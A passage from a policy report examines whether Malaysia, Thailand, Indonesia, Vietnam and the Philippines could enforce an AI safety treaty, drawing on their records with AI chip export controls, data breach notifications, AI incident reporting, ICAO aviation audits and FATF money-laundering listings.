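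Singapore's investigation suggests that governments need not wait for a foreign request before acting. Its police acted on an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, and charged the first three men in February 2025. In a separate 2025 probe that included Megaspeed, Singapore said on 12 November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. That probe has not led to reported charges against Megaspeed, and the limited American help may be one reason.

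### Cutting off the blacklisted companies

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding seven Megaspeed entities to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide American technology to organisations on this list. On 24 November, the Malaysian government said it would advise data centre operators not to host, rent space to or serve the seven entities, according to The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026).

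Reports differ on how many of the seven US-blacklisted firms are Malaysian. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) counts three, including PT Megaspeed International. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Malaysian ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion. The ministry is almost certainly right, because "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

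They also differ on whether Malaysia ordered operators to cut ties or only advised them to. The difference matters legally because the Entity List is American, and a Malaysian operator that ignored it would not necessarily break any Malaysian rule. In practice, the advice may work as well as an order. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value that month as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. A banker told Teoh that once the United States investigates a company, "no lender will touch you".

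This form of enforcement requires few resources from Malaysia. It works on companies that need American chips and bank loans, including nearly every large data centre operator, but not on a small company that already has its servers and wants to stay unnoticed.

### "Give us a list"

On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the government had asked Washington to name the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into the country. According to The News International, he asked, "How do they expect us to enforce if we don't even know" who the importers are. Malaysian regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's local data centre customers. With the list, they could record shipments in a public registry and check that the chips had not gone elsewhere.

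Malaysia has the most advanced chip controls of the five states, 117 known data centre projects and a customs department that has caught smugglers, but its trade minister could not say who had brought the chips in. This is a serious admission from a state that would have to report its chips to an international body.

Requesting delivery records is reasonable because an inventory alone can't show what is missing. Suppose officials count 940 servers at a company in Johor. Without another figure to compare, they will record 940 and leave. If the seller's records show that it delivered 1,000, they can ask where the other 60 are. The delivery figure has to come from outside the site, and usually from outside the country.

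Washington may not have a complete list either. Before 19 November 2026, a supplier generally did not need a licence to sell to a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent company, so there were no licence applications to compile one from. Many servers also never pass through American customs because they ship directly from factories in Taiwan or elsewhere. Nvidia and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro hold most of the sales records for the chips already in Malaysia, which is one reason for proposals to give chip makers monitoring duties.

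The position is better for new shipments, because licence applications and reports on exempt American buyers should together give BIS the names of nearly all lawful purchasers. American law treats licence applications as confidential but lets the Commerce Department release them if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. Helping Malaysia enforce an American rule would seem to qualify.

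### Enforcing another country's rule

Malaysia could object that the United States is asking it to enforce a foreign rule without giving it the necessary data, and much of the timeline supports this. On 18 November, the day before the new rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister was still seeking official details of what the rule required. Singapore had already complained about the lack of American help, and BIS threatened states that tolerate evasion before telling them which companies to watch.

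Anwar said on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit, but would not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing. The November rule is meant to limit Chinese computing power, and Malaysia trades heavily with both China and the United States, so it has little reason to do more than it must.

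The objection is weaker for Malaysia's own law. The re-export permit is Malaysian, and *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the deputy trade minister promised on 19 November to review past shipments under domestic law. When Malaysia introduced the permit in July 2025, it could also have asked importers to declare AI chips and asked data centres to name their end users, since nothing in American law prevented either.

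It could begin with a letter to the 117 approved projects, asking each operator that is already running for the number, serial numbers and owner of its AI chips, and for the name of each tenant. MIDA was able to arrange a warning to operators about the Entity List within a day. Checking the answers would not be expensive. If two officials spent three days at every site:

117 × 2 × 3 = 702 working days

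That is about three officials for a year, and fewer while some sites are still under construction. They would need to see the servers running, because a count would not expose non-working replicas. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others over servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that auditors had been shown such replicas.

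Malaysia can find out for itself which chips are in its data centres today, but it needs sellers' records to learn which have already left. It would still need those records under a safety treaty that it had helped to write. It might be more willing to enforce such a treaty, though, because a rule that applied equally to American, Chinese and Malaysian companies would be easier to defend in parliament than one directed at a major trading partner. Its record in 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence of what it can find out than of how hard it would work for a treaty it supported.

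### Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines

The other four states have fewer chips to track and even less of a record.

| State | Law on strategic goods | American licence needed for shipments? | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Act of 2019 on goods related to weapons of mass destruction | Yes, since November 2026 | Megaspeed entity on the Entity List |
| Indonesia | No single law | Yes, since November 2026 | Megaspeed entity on the Entity List; chips rented to a Shanghai company |
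| Vietnam | Decree of October 2025 | Not on the new list, but possibly under an older one | None found |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act of 2015 | Not for the country as such | None found |

All four can use general customs law against a false declaration. It is less clear whether an honestly declared AI server needs an export permit. Lists of strategic goods mostly follow international agreements on weapons and sensitive technology, which have no equivalent of the American category for AI chips. Malaysia's list did not include the chips, so in 2025 it used its catch-all clause.

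Thailand's Department of Foreign Trade administers an Act meant to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. To stop a shipment of AI servers, an official would probably have to link it to such a programme, and it is not clear that a company training a chatbot in Shanghai would count as one. Thailand is attracting large data centres from American and Chinese companies, so its officials are likely to face this question.

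Indonesia spreads its controls on sensitive exports across its trade, customs, nuclear, chemical and defence rules. Its best-known case involved no smuggling at all. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that a Shanghai AI company would use them remotely. Each of those chips scores about 40,000 on the American measure:

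2,300 × 40,000 = 92 million, or more than seven times the November 2026 threshold

The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time. Under the new rule, Indosat would need an American licence to continue it after February, unless the chips ran only recommender systems. Indonesian law gives no agency an obvious reason to know about the contract. The communication ministry registers online services that people in Indonesia use, but this service was for a customer in China.

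Vietnam adopted its decree on strategic trade control in October 2025, under pressure from Washington over goods passing through the country. The Ministry of Industry and Trade leads its implementation. Vietnam also brought data centre and cloud services under its telecommunications law in 2025, which gives the government a list of providers, but not of their customers or chips. Vietnam is not among the five countries in the November rule, but the rule also restored licence requirements for several older groups of countries. Vietnam was in one of those groups when Washington first restricted chip sales to them in 2023, and if it still is, chip sales to Vietnam would need licences again.

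The Philippines has the most suitable law on paper. Its Act covers imports and transit as well as exports, and also "reassignment", which means changing the end user or the use of strategic goods after they have entered the country. Malaysian regulators don't see this step when the Johor company sells 30 servers to a firm in Penang. The Act applies to AI servers only if they are on the Philippine list of strategic goods, and the office that administers the Act has no publicly reported chip case.

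Chip shipments may now shift to the states with the least enforcement experience. A trader who can't get a licence to send chips to Malaysia could order them for Manila, since the November rule requires no licence for the Philippines unless the buyer is Chinese-owned or the chips are for a data centre serving Chinese companies. Philippine customs officers, who have little experience of looking for AI servers, would then see a declaration for computer equipment.

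## Learning of incidents

Officials who suspect that chips are missing from a data centre can count them, but they can't investigate an incident they have never heard of, and the company or hospital involved may prefer to keep quiet. Of the five states, only Vietnam imposes a general duty to report AI incidents, and its online portal opened in August 2026, too recently to show whether the duty works. The nearest evidence comes from personal data breaches, which organisations in all five states must now report by law.

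Suppose patient files leak from a private clinic. Other clinics can learn from the leak only if someone at the clinic notices it, the managers judge that the law requires a notice, they send it in time, the authority investigates, and the authority publishes what went wrong. If each of those five steps succeeded seven times out of ten, the share of leaks that produced a public lesson would be:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = about 0.17, or one in six

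| State | Deadline | What an organisation must report | Recipient | Known count of notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 72 hours | Breaches that cause significant harm or affect more than 1,000 people | Personal Data Protection Commissioner | None found |
| Philippines | 72 hours; full report within five days | Breaches of sensitive data, or data useful for identity fraud, with a real risk of serious harm | National Privacy Commission | 283 in 2023 |
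| Thailand | 72 hours | Breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Thai data protection authority | 355 in the nine months to June 2024 |
| Indonesia | Three days | Any failure to protect personal data | The planned authority; for now the communication ministry | None found |
| Vietnam | 72 hours | Violations that could harm security, public order, or a person's health, honour or property | Ministry of Public Security | None found |

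The three-day deadline probably comes from the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016. The thresholds for reporting differ more than the deadlines. If a shop loses a list of 1,500 customers' names and phone numbers, it must tell the Malaysian Commissioner even if nobody suffers significant harm, as CMS's *New Guidelines on Mandatory Breach Notifications under Malaysia’s Personal Data Protection Act* explains. In the Philippines, the shop could argue that the list is not sensitive and creates no serious risk. If an international body added up the five countries' notices, its total would combine incidents reported under different thresholds.

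### Who notices first

Organisations often learn of their own leaks from outsiders. The National Privacy Commission's *In re* (2023), an order about the Philippine Statistics Authority, recounts that on 7 October 2023 an employee of the agency came across a Facebook post advertising a sample of the agency's database. The agency's filing in the commission's online system is dated 10 October, about as late as the rule allows.

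In October 2026 a cybersecurity research firm found evidence that someone had copied nearly 69 gigabytes of database backups linked to the Philippine government's overseas employment systems. The National Privacy Commission (NPC) then opened an investigation, according to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC probes alleged theft of 68GB of DMW-linked database backups* (2026). Reports of a series of cyberattacks on government agencies followed a week later, and Newsbytes.PH's *NPC checking data leaks following Nov. 5 cyberattack reports* (2026) describes the commission's effort to verify them. In both cases, someone other than the agency holding the data gave the first public account.

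In a smaller case in July 2026, Malaysia's data protection department began investigating after a telecoms customer's account and phone bill details appeared on social media, as Awani's *JPDP siasat kebocoran maklumat peribadi Khairul Aming* (2026) reports. The customer was a celebrity, and the leak would probably have attracted much less attention otherwise.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is far easier to notice. On 20 June 2024 it hit the temporary national data centre in Surabaya, where Indonesia's communication ministry hosted other agencies' systems. Immigration checks for air passengers soon broke down. The government confirmed the cause four days later. It refused to pay the $8 million ransom, and officials admitted that most of the data in the centre had no backup. In early July the attackers released the decryption key for free, and a director general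 at the ministry resigned.

The ministry first counted 210 affected institutions and later 282, so even the operator needed days to work out whose systems it had lost. A breach notice would have been of little use, because the ministry that ran the centre was also standing in for the data protection authority, which had not been set up. Kurniawan reports that from 16 January 2027, Regulation 33 spells out what companies must do after a breach. If the president has not set up the authority by then, the ministry will presumably keep receiving notices about its own systems.

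In March 2024, ransomware took VNDirect, one of Vietnam's largest stockbrokers, offline for about a week. In October 2025, hackers published customer data from Vietnam Airlines, including about 7.3 million email addresses. They had taken the data from a customer service platform run by a foreign technology partner. Such a theft may leave no trace on the airline's own computers, so the airline depends on its partner to find it.

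### Reasons to report and reasons to keep quiet

Thailand has fined organisations for failing to report breaches or notify others of them more often than for anything except poor security. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, this failure was among the grounds in four of the five cases announced in August 2025, all except the state agency's. J.I.B. had also missed the reporting deadline. The authority received 530 breach reports over two nine-month periods, so a company that reports on time seems to have little reason to fear a fine.

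The ceilings favour honesty as well, since Thai law allows up to 3 million baht (about $90,000) for poor security and another 3 million for not reporting. Suppose a retailer with poor security discovers a leak. If it reports, it has a 5% chance of the maximum security fine. If it hides the leak, there is a 10% chance that the authority traces it and imposes both fines:

Reporting: 0.05 × 3 million = 150,000 baht

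Hiding: 0.10 × 6 million = 600,000 baht

On these assumptions, hiding an incident saves a company money only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%. But this calculation leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which are both reasons to keep quiet.

In Malaysia, the damages a company owes after a leak can far exceed the fine for not reporting it. A company that fails to report a breach risks a fine of up to 250,000 ringgit (about $60,000), and its officers risk up to two years in prison. Conventus Law's *Cyber Breach Counsel Update* describes a case in which a former clerk at Public Bank disclosed a corporate customer's account details, and the Federal Court ordered the bank to pay 90 million ringgit in damages, 360 times the maximum fine. The case was unusual, but a company's lawyers will know about it when they decide whether a doubtful leak must be reported. Another leak, of 46.2 million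 mobile phone accounts, led to a dispute between Malaysia's communications commission and a contractor. The dispute went through arbitration and then, in 2023, led to a lawsuit against the commission's officers.

Malaysia's breach reporting duty took effect on 1 June 2025, and a year later there was no widely reported trend of enforcement arising from notices, according to Conventus Law. A year without one is weak evidence, since Thailand's first fine came two years after its Act took full effect. The number of notices would be better evidence. SoyaCincau's *3,699 personal data breaches reported in Malaysia since 2017* (2022) attributes that total to the department's director and covers 2017 to August 2022, an average of about 650 reports a year when reporting was still voluntary. Many of these were probably complaints from the public, so a lower count of company notices today would not necessarily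 mean that reporting had declined.

In Vietnam, the police ministry's power to suspend data processing is a stronger reason to report than the small fine for keeping quiet.

### Unfinished reports in the Philippines

The Philippine commission takes breach notices through an online system. After the first notice, an organisation must file a full report within five days of discovering the breach. It can also ask for more time to tell the people affected, permission to tell them by other means, or an exemption from telling them.

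Some organisations had been asking for an exemption and a postponement at once, which is contradictory, because only someone who owes a notice can postpone it. The commission ruled out such combined requests in an advisory of May 2026. According to the law firm Quisumbing Torres (2026), under the advisory a pending request also does not pause the five-day deadline, and the commission's silence does not count as approval. Another firm, DivinaLaw (2026), warns that missing the deadline can lead to a fine.

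Government agencies were missing the deadline six months later. On 10 November the commission confirmed receiving breach notices from ten of them, including the tax bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC confirms data breach reports from 10 gov't agencies* (2026). It sent show-cause orders to seven government bodies on 27 November and to four more on 2 December for not filing full reports on time. Newsbytes.PH's *NPC flags DICT, PSA, 9 others over missing full data breach reports* (2026) names at least six of the ten agencies among these eleven. One was the ICT department, to which the commission is attached and which runs the national computer emergency response team. Another was the statistics authority, three years after its leak on Facebook.

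The commission issued eleven orders against public bodies in under a week, which is good evidence that it is willing to confront the state, but also that the state does not yet take the rule seriously. In 2018 the commission summoned officials from seven government agencies and academic institutions that had failed to report attacks on their websites, according to Philstar's *Government agencies, schools summoned over data breach* (2018). The agencies in 2026 had at least sent a first notice.

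The full report matters because first accounts are often wrong. The VERA Files commentary *DICT hello anybody home* reports that officials gave early assurances after the leaks at PhilHealth and the statistics authority, and that attackers published citizens' data weeks later. An international body that relied on first notices would have passed those assurances on to other countries.

### What happens to a notice

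In 2023 the National Privacy Commission received 283 breach notices, 231 from private organisations and 52 from government. Its investigators finished final evaluations of 116 breaches that year and sent them to the commissioners for decision. Some of the 116 probably concerned earlier years. If both numbers stayed the same, 167 notices a year would go without a final evaluation:

283 − 116 = 167

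A clerical error can prevent the public from learning from investigations. The text of the commission's annual report attributes 130 breaches to human error and 115 to malicious attacks, but the table beside it reverses the two figures. A hospital deciding whether to train its staff or strengthen its defences against hackers would draw opposite conclusions from the text and the table.

The commission can work quickly when it can get the evidence. In October 2025 someone offered data on a criminal forum that supposedly came from GCash, a Philippine mobile wallet. On 27 October the commission ordered the operator to preserve its system logs, hand over technical documents and give investigators a live demonstration. Context.ph's *NPC clears GCash of alleged data breach* (2025) reports that by 1 November the commission had concluded there was no evidence of a breach in the wallet's systems. The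 case is a useful test even though the alarm was false, because the commission needs the same access to a company's records to clear it as to find a violation.

### Notices per million people

Australia has required organisations to report serious breaches since 2018, and its privacy regulator received 1,205 notices in 2025, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. With about 27.6 million Australians and 115.8 million Filipinos, the rates are:

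Philippines, 2023: 283 ÷ 115.8 = about 2.4 notices per million people

Australia, 2025: 1,205 ÷ 27.6 = about 44 notices per million people

Australia's rate is 18 times the Philippine one. The two figures come from different years, but that explains little of the gap, since the Australian total grew by only 8% from 2024 to 2025. The Australian regulator did announce a further rise in October, which OAIC (2026) attributes partly to large-scale breaches. Thailand's 355 notices in nine months equal about 6.6 per million people a year. Hong Kong, where reporting was voluntary, received 246 notices in 2025, or about 33 per million people, according to The Standard's *HK data breaches surge by 21 percent last year*.

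Filipino organisations appear to conceal most of their breaches. If breaches were as common per person as in Australia, the Philippines would have about 5,000 reportable ones a year, and the commission would hear of 6% of them.

But notices come from organisations, and a richer country has more organisations with large computerised records. Australian national income per head is about $62,000, some 13 times the Philippine figure. Per dollar of income, the gap in notices between the two countries shrinks from 18 times to about 1.4 times, and Thailand ranks ahead of Australia. That correction may go too far, because tens of millions of Filipinos use mobile wallets and online lenders that expose their data much as Australians' data is exposed. The rate also depends on the threshold for notification and on whether companies notice the theft. A low rate could therefore mean few breaches, poor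 detection, a narrow duty to notify or concealment, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

A better test would start with leaks discovered independently of breach reports. Officials could take 50 Philippine datasets that criminals had offered for sale, confirm that they were genuine, and check how many of the affected organisations had reported the breach before the sale became public. If ten had, the reporting rate would be about 20%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Thailand's authority could do the same with the leaks its web crawler finds.

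### An overdose leaves no stolen file

In the earlier example of the hospital in Cebu whose dosing software recommended too much of a drug, no data has leaked, so no outsider will find the evidence for sale. Nurses see symptoms that could also come from the illness or a tired doctor's mistake. The hospital may not know that an AI model was involved if it bought the software from a local supplier that pays a foreign developer for access to the model.

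| What an investigator needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| What happened to the patients, and when | The hospital |
| Name of the software and its supplier | The hospital |
| Which model the software used, and which version | The supplier |
| The request sent to the model and its answer | The developer abroad, and perhaps the supplier |
| Whether the same error occurred elsewhere | Nobody, unless several hospitals report or the developer looks |

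The GCash method would fail here. The commission could order a Philippine company to preserve its logs, but a developer in California may have deleted its logs after a few weeks, and a Philippine order would be hard to enforce against it. The supplier is the best target for an order because it has an office in the country and could keep its own copy of every request and answer.

Rare errors are also invisible to any single hospital. Suppose the software makes a dangerous recommendation once in every 2,000 uses, and the hospital uses it ten times a day:

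10 × 365 ÷ 2,000 = about 1.8 dangerous errors a year

About two bad doses a year at one hospital would look like ordinary mistakes. Across 40 hospitals there would be about 73, and a regulator that saw them together would soon notice that they involved the same software. If each hospital recognised and reported only one error in twenty, the regulator would receive three or four reports a year. That might still be enough for it to notice the link if each report named the product. An international body could collect such reports from several countries, but only if the national authorities recorded the name of the software and not just "medication error".

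The 72-hour deadline would need changing too. For a data breach, the 72 hours start when the organisation knows or reasonably believes that data has leaked. A hospital might need weeks to establish that software caused an overdose, and a lawyer could argue that it had nothing to report until then. A duty to report AI incidents would work better if the 72 hours started when staff first suspected the software, with a full report to follow.

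### Vietnam's duty and the OECD's form

Vietnam's AI law requires serious incidents to be reported. These are events that cause or risk causing significant harm to people's lives, health, rights or property, among other things. The developer and provider must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help to resolve it. Reports go through the same portal as the register of AI systems.

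On paper, this reporting duty covers the Cebu case better than any data protection law does. A hospital in Da Nang would have to report the overdoses even though dosing software is not on the high-risk list. The definition includes the risk of harm, so near misses count too, such as a dose that a nurse stopped in time. But the hospital can only comply if it knows the software is AI, and there is no schedule of fines for failing to report. The foreign developer has the logs but may never learn what happened to the patients.

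The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering the event, the harm, the people affected and the AI system itself. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly have led to harm. If Vietnam and the Philippines used the format, an analyst could compare their hospital reports, which is impossible with their breach notices. Indonesia and Thailand have applied to join the OECD, so they have a reason to adopt the format early.

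The format is voluntary, and those filing reports can include only what they know. The hospital could describe the harm but would probably leave the model's name blank. The OECD's own incident monitor collects news stories instead of submitted reports, so it would miss an overdose that no journalist had heard about.

The Philippines already has a form that could capture some of these cases. Besides urgent notices, the National Privacy Commission requires an annual report of all security incidents, including those too minor for a notice. The report counts incidents by cause, including hacking, theft, hardware failure and software failure. The commission could add a category for errors by AI systems, although it might need a wider mandate to collect cases in which no personal data was at risk. The reports contain only totals, so the commission would have to ask for details, but it would know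 which hospitals to contact.

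## What aviation, anti-money-laundering and nuclear rules show

International regimes in other fields have relied on the five states for decades, though the states' records on personal data, platforms, chips and incidents might suggest that an AI safety regime could not rely on them for much. Thai inspectors certify airlines that fly to Tokyo, Philippine officials look for laundered money in Manila's casinos, and Indonesia accounts for the uranium in its research reactors. Foreign auditors check this work and have failed some of it, so there is a record of how these governments respond to a bad result.

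### Auditing the regulator instead of the airline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines and airports but does not inspect them. Each state supervises its own airlines and airports, and ICAO audits the state. Its auditors examine eight elements, including aviation law, detailed regulations, qualified staff, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues (ICAO 2026). A state's score is the percentage of the auditors' questions that it answers satisfactorily.

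Because the auditors score each element separately, they can record that a state has good regulations but lacks the staff to apply them. In airport oversight, Asia-Pacific states averaged 71% for regulations in April 2026 but only 49% each for qualified staff and resolving safety issues. Regulators told ICAO's auditors that they struggle to attract and keep inspectors. The staff score has risen from 33% in 2017, the largest increase of any element, though ICAO changed its questions twice in that period.

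| State | Score for airport oversight | Latest ICAO check |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 84.62% | Full audit, August–September 2025 |
| Vietnam | 83.72% | Full audit, May 2024 |
| Indonesia | 69.23% | Validation visit, October 2017 |
| Malaysia | 47.90% | Off-site check, September–October 2020 |
| Philippines | 45.37% | Validation visit, May–June 2017 |

These scores cover one of eight audit areas, but they show that a state's record in one field is a poor guide to its record in another. Vietnam has reported no fines on organisations under its data protection law, yet it scores far better than Malaysia, which has the most advanced chip controls of the five states.

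The scores also go out of date. North Korea's 84.25% dates from 2008 and still puts it above Vietnam. ICAO completed 15 audits in 2025, and it has 193 member states:

193 ÷ 15 = about 13 years for a full round

An AI regulator audited in 2027 would then wait until 2040 for its next audit, unless the auditors found a reason to come back sooner. States can also put off an audit. ICAO postponed its audit of the Philippines from March 2025 to September 2026 at the country's request. In the meantime, ICAO staff trained 155 people from the Philippine regulator, according to CAAP's *Workshop on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025).

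### What a bad mark cost

ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", known as a red flag, when it finds a serious gap in a state's oversight. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but other states can refuse entry to the flagged state's airlines. The United States rates foreign regulators itself, and airlines from a state it places in Category 2 cannot add flights to America. The European Union publishes an airline blacklist, which can include every airline that a particular regulator supervises.

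Four of the five states have been in Category 2:

| State | US downgrade | Rating restored | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | April 2007 | August 2016 | 9.3 |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | 6.2 |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9.4 |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | 2.9 |

Recovery took seven years on average. In the Philippines, Rappler reports, satisfying ICAO took at least four heads of the regulator, four transport secretaries and two presidents. ICAO's visiting team told officials in early 2013 that it would recommend lifting the red flag, according to Philstar's *Palace* (2013). The airlines still had to wait for separate American and European decisions. The EU had banned every Philippine airline in 2010 and did not clear the last of them until 2015.

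Indonesia had two fatal crashes in early 2007, and the EU banned all its airlines that July. Parliament passed a new aviation law in 2009. The EU lifted its ban on Garuda, the national carrier, that year, but did not clear all the others until June 2018. Four months later, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Java, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found faults in both Boeing's design and the airline's maintenance. Indonesia had passed an audit, but weaknesses remained that its regulator was supposed to catch.

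Thailand's recovery is the best documented. ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in 2015, when the country's overall score was 33.53%, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Within months the government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). According to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*, ICAO lifted the red flag in September 2017, when the score was still only 41.11%. Thailand had fixed the dangers behind the red flag first and left many other problems for later.

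By May 2019 the score was 65.83%. Thailand had dealt with everything outstanding except accident investigation, which had to wait because ICAO was short of experts in it. A new set of questions then lowered the score to 61.60% in 2022, although nothing had necessarily changed in Thailand. After the full audit in 2025 the score was 88.03%, above ICAO's global target of 85%.

Some of that last 26-point jump probably reflects better preparation for the audit rather than safer flying. CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026) describes mock interviews, a command centre to find documents for the auditors, and a folder of translated evidence for every question. But the folders had to contain regulations, approvals and inspection records, and American assessors reached a similar view to ICAO's. They came in November 2024 and raised 36 findings,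 according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). They restored the top rating only after Thailand had responded.

Countries in the audit programme also received help. CAAT thanks the aviation authorities of Singapore, France, the European Union and the United States for their advice, and ICAO lists airport assistance missions to Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam. A regulator that fails an audit can therefore get advice from some of the same authorities that might bar its airlines.

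The Thai case shows that weak enforcement today does not always rule a state out of a treaty. Thailand's aviation oversight looked unfit in 2015, but ten years later it met the world target. A treaty might have to wait that long for a state's enforcement to improve.

### Why the penalty worked

Other countries can refuse to let an unsafe airline land. The airline then loses money, which gives it a strong reason to press its own government to fix the regulator. Philippine newspapers reported the 2013 ICAO audit result as news about flights to Europe and America, as in the Inquirer's *CAAP passes ICAO audit—Abaya*.

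Thailand seems to have acted faster when it had more to lose. It satisfied ICAO in about two years, when the red flag was blocking new flights to Japan and South Korea, but took more than nine to regain the top American rating. According to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), the low rating stopped Thai airlines from starting or expanding services to the United States. But Thai Airways had ended its last American route a few weeks before the downgrade, so the government had less reason to hurry.

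Officials may overstate the benefits of a good rating. CAAT (2025) presented United Airlines' return to Bangkok in October 2025, after more than 11 years, as a sign of renewed confidence. But United had left before the 2015 downgrade, which restricted Thai airlines, not American ones. Thailand.go.th's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* gives better evidence of the benefits. It says Thai airlines can now fly to the United States and expand to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

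### The money-laundering list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the global standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries evaluate each state by comparing its laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and judging, on 11 outcomes, whether its system works in practice.

FATF puts a state with serious gaps on its "grey list", with an action plan and deadlines. It puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks banks everywhere to take extra care with them or cut ties. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), before a state leaves the grey list, FATF decides that the state has substantially completed its plan, then sends a team to verify that the reforms have begun and are being sustained.

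FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed states. Many banks react to the listing anyway, partly because their own regulators expect it. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime bureau told American institutions to consider FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

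### The Philippines: a law with the casinos left out

FATF put the Philippines on its first blacklist in 2000. Congress passed an anti-money-laundering act in September 2001, just before a deadline for countermeasures, and FATF removed the country in 2005. But the act did not cover casinos. In February 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, sent it to a bank branch in Manila, and moved much of it through casinos that had no duty to report it. Congress added casinos to the act in 2017.

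Outside pressure had quickly produced a law, but for more than a decade it did not cover an influential industry. FATF then grey-listed the country in June 2021 and removed it from the list on 21 February 2025, a date recorded in FATF's *Vietnam*, which also lists its decisions on other states. This time the government had to do more than pass legislation. It had to show, among other things, that it supervised casino junkets, which bring in high-spending gamblers, and that investigations and prosecutions for money laundering had increased.

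That is better evidence of enforcement than the 2001 act was, though a government that needs to show more prosecutions can bring many small ones. The number of cases in 2026 and 2027, when nobody is threatening to keep the country on the list, will show whether the increase lasts.

### Vietnam: three years on the list

Vietnam was under FATF monitoring from 2010 to February 2014 and returned to the grey list in June 2023. Nguyen reports in *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list* that the government promised 17 actions over two years. All the deadlines expired in May 2025. In June 2026 FATF credited Vietnam with only "some steps" and still listed ten areas needing work, including more money-laundering prosecutions and reliable information on who really owns companies.

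Vietnam's central bank reported "significant strides" against money laundering by October 2025, according to VNBA's *Vietnam intensifies anti-money laundering efforts, pushing to exit FATF grey list* (2025). A year later, however, FATF expressed significant concern at the pace of Vietnam's progress and said it would consider next steps unless there was tangible improvement by its next meeting, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026). An AI regime that relied on national self-reports would receive only accounts like the central bank's.

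Vietnam has not got far enough for the usual complaint about paperwork to apply. A regional review still rated 21 of the 40 recommendations as partially compliant and three as non-compliant, according to AMLP Forum's *APGML finds that Vietnam makes measurable progress in combating ML TF*:

(21 + 3) ÷ 40 = 60%

Those ratings concern laws and regulations, not results, so 60% of the paperwork was itself incomplete.

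FATF's statements have had some effect on when Vietnam acts. A week after the June 2026 statement, the government adopted a new national plan to get off the list "while safeguarding national interests" (Vietnam Law Magazine, *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering, terrorist financing*, 2026). In August, 94.6% of lawmakers voted for amendments to the banking and anti-money-laundering laws (Viet Nam News, *Crypto assets added to anti-money laundering law*, 2026).

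Vietnam responded much faster to a different list. On 17 February 2026 the EU put Vietnam on its list of states that do not cooperate on tax, and less than eight months later, in October, it took Vietnam off. *Viet Nam 2026 a clear constructive roadmap to restore EU tax compliance* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, had called the problem a "technical compliance matter" and planned for decrees by June and a working information-exchange unit by July. According to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Removed from EU Tax Blacklist* (2026), the EU moved the country to Annex II, its list of states whose promises it is still monitoring. The EU accepted a commitment and initial progress, whereas FATF wants prosecutions and a visit before it removes any country.

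Part of the explanation may be that the grey list has not hurt Vietnam much. Its economy grew by about 8% in 2025, well over a year after the listing. Blacklisting would do more harm, and it has happened to Myanmar, in the same region. According to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), Myanmar's plan expired in September 2021, and FATF blacklisted the country 13 months later, in October 2022, with most of the plan still undone. By October 2026, Vietnam was 17 months past its own deadline.

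### Did listing change more than the law?

Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed states were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. Her finding is about passing laws, which is the easiest stage of compliance.

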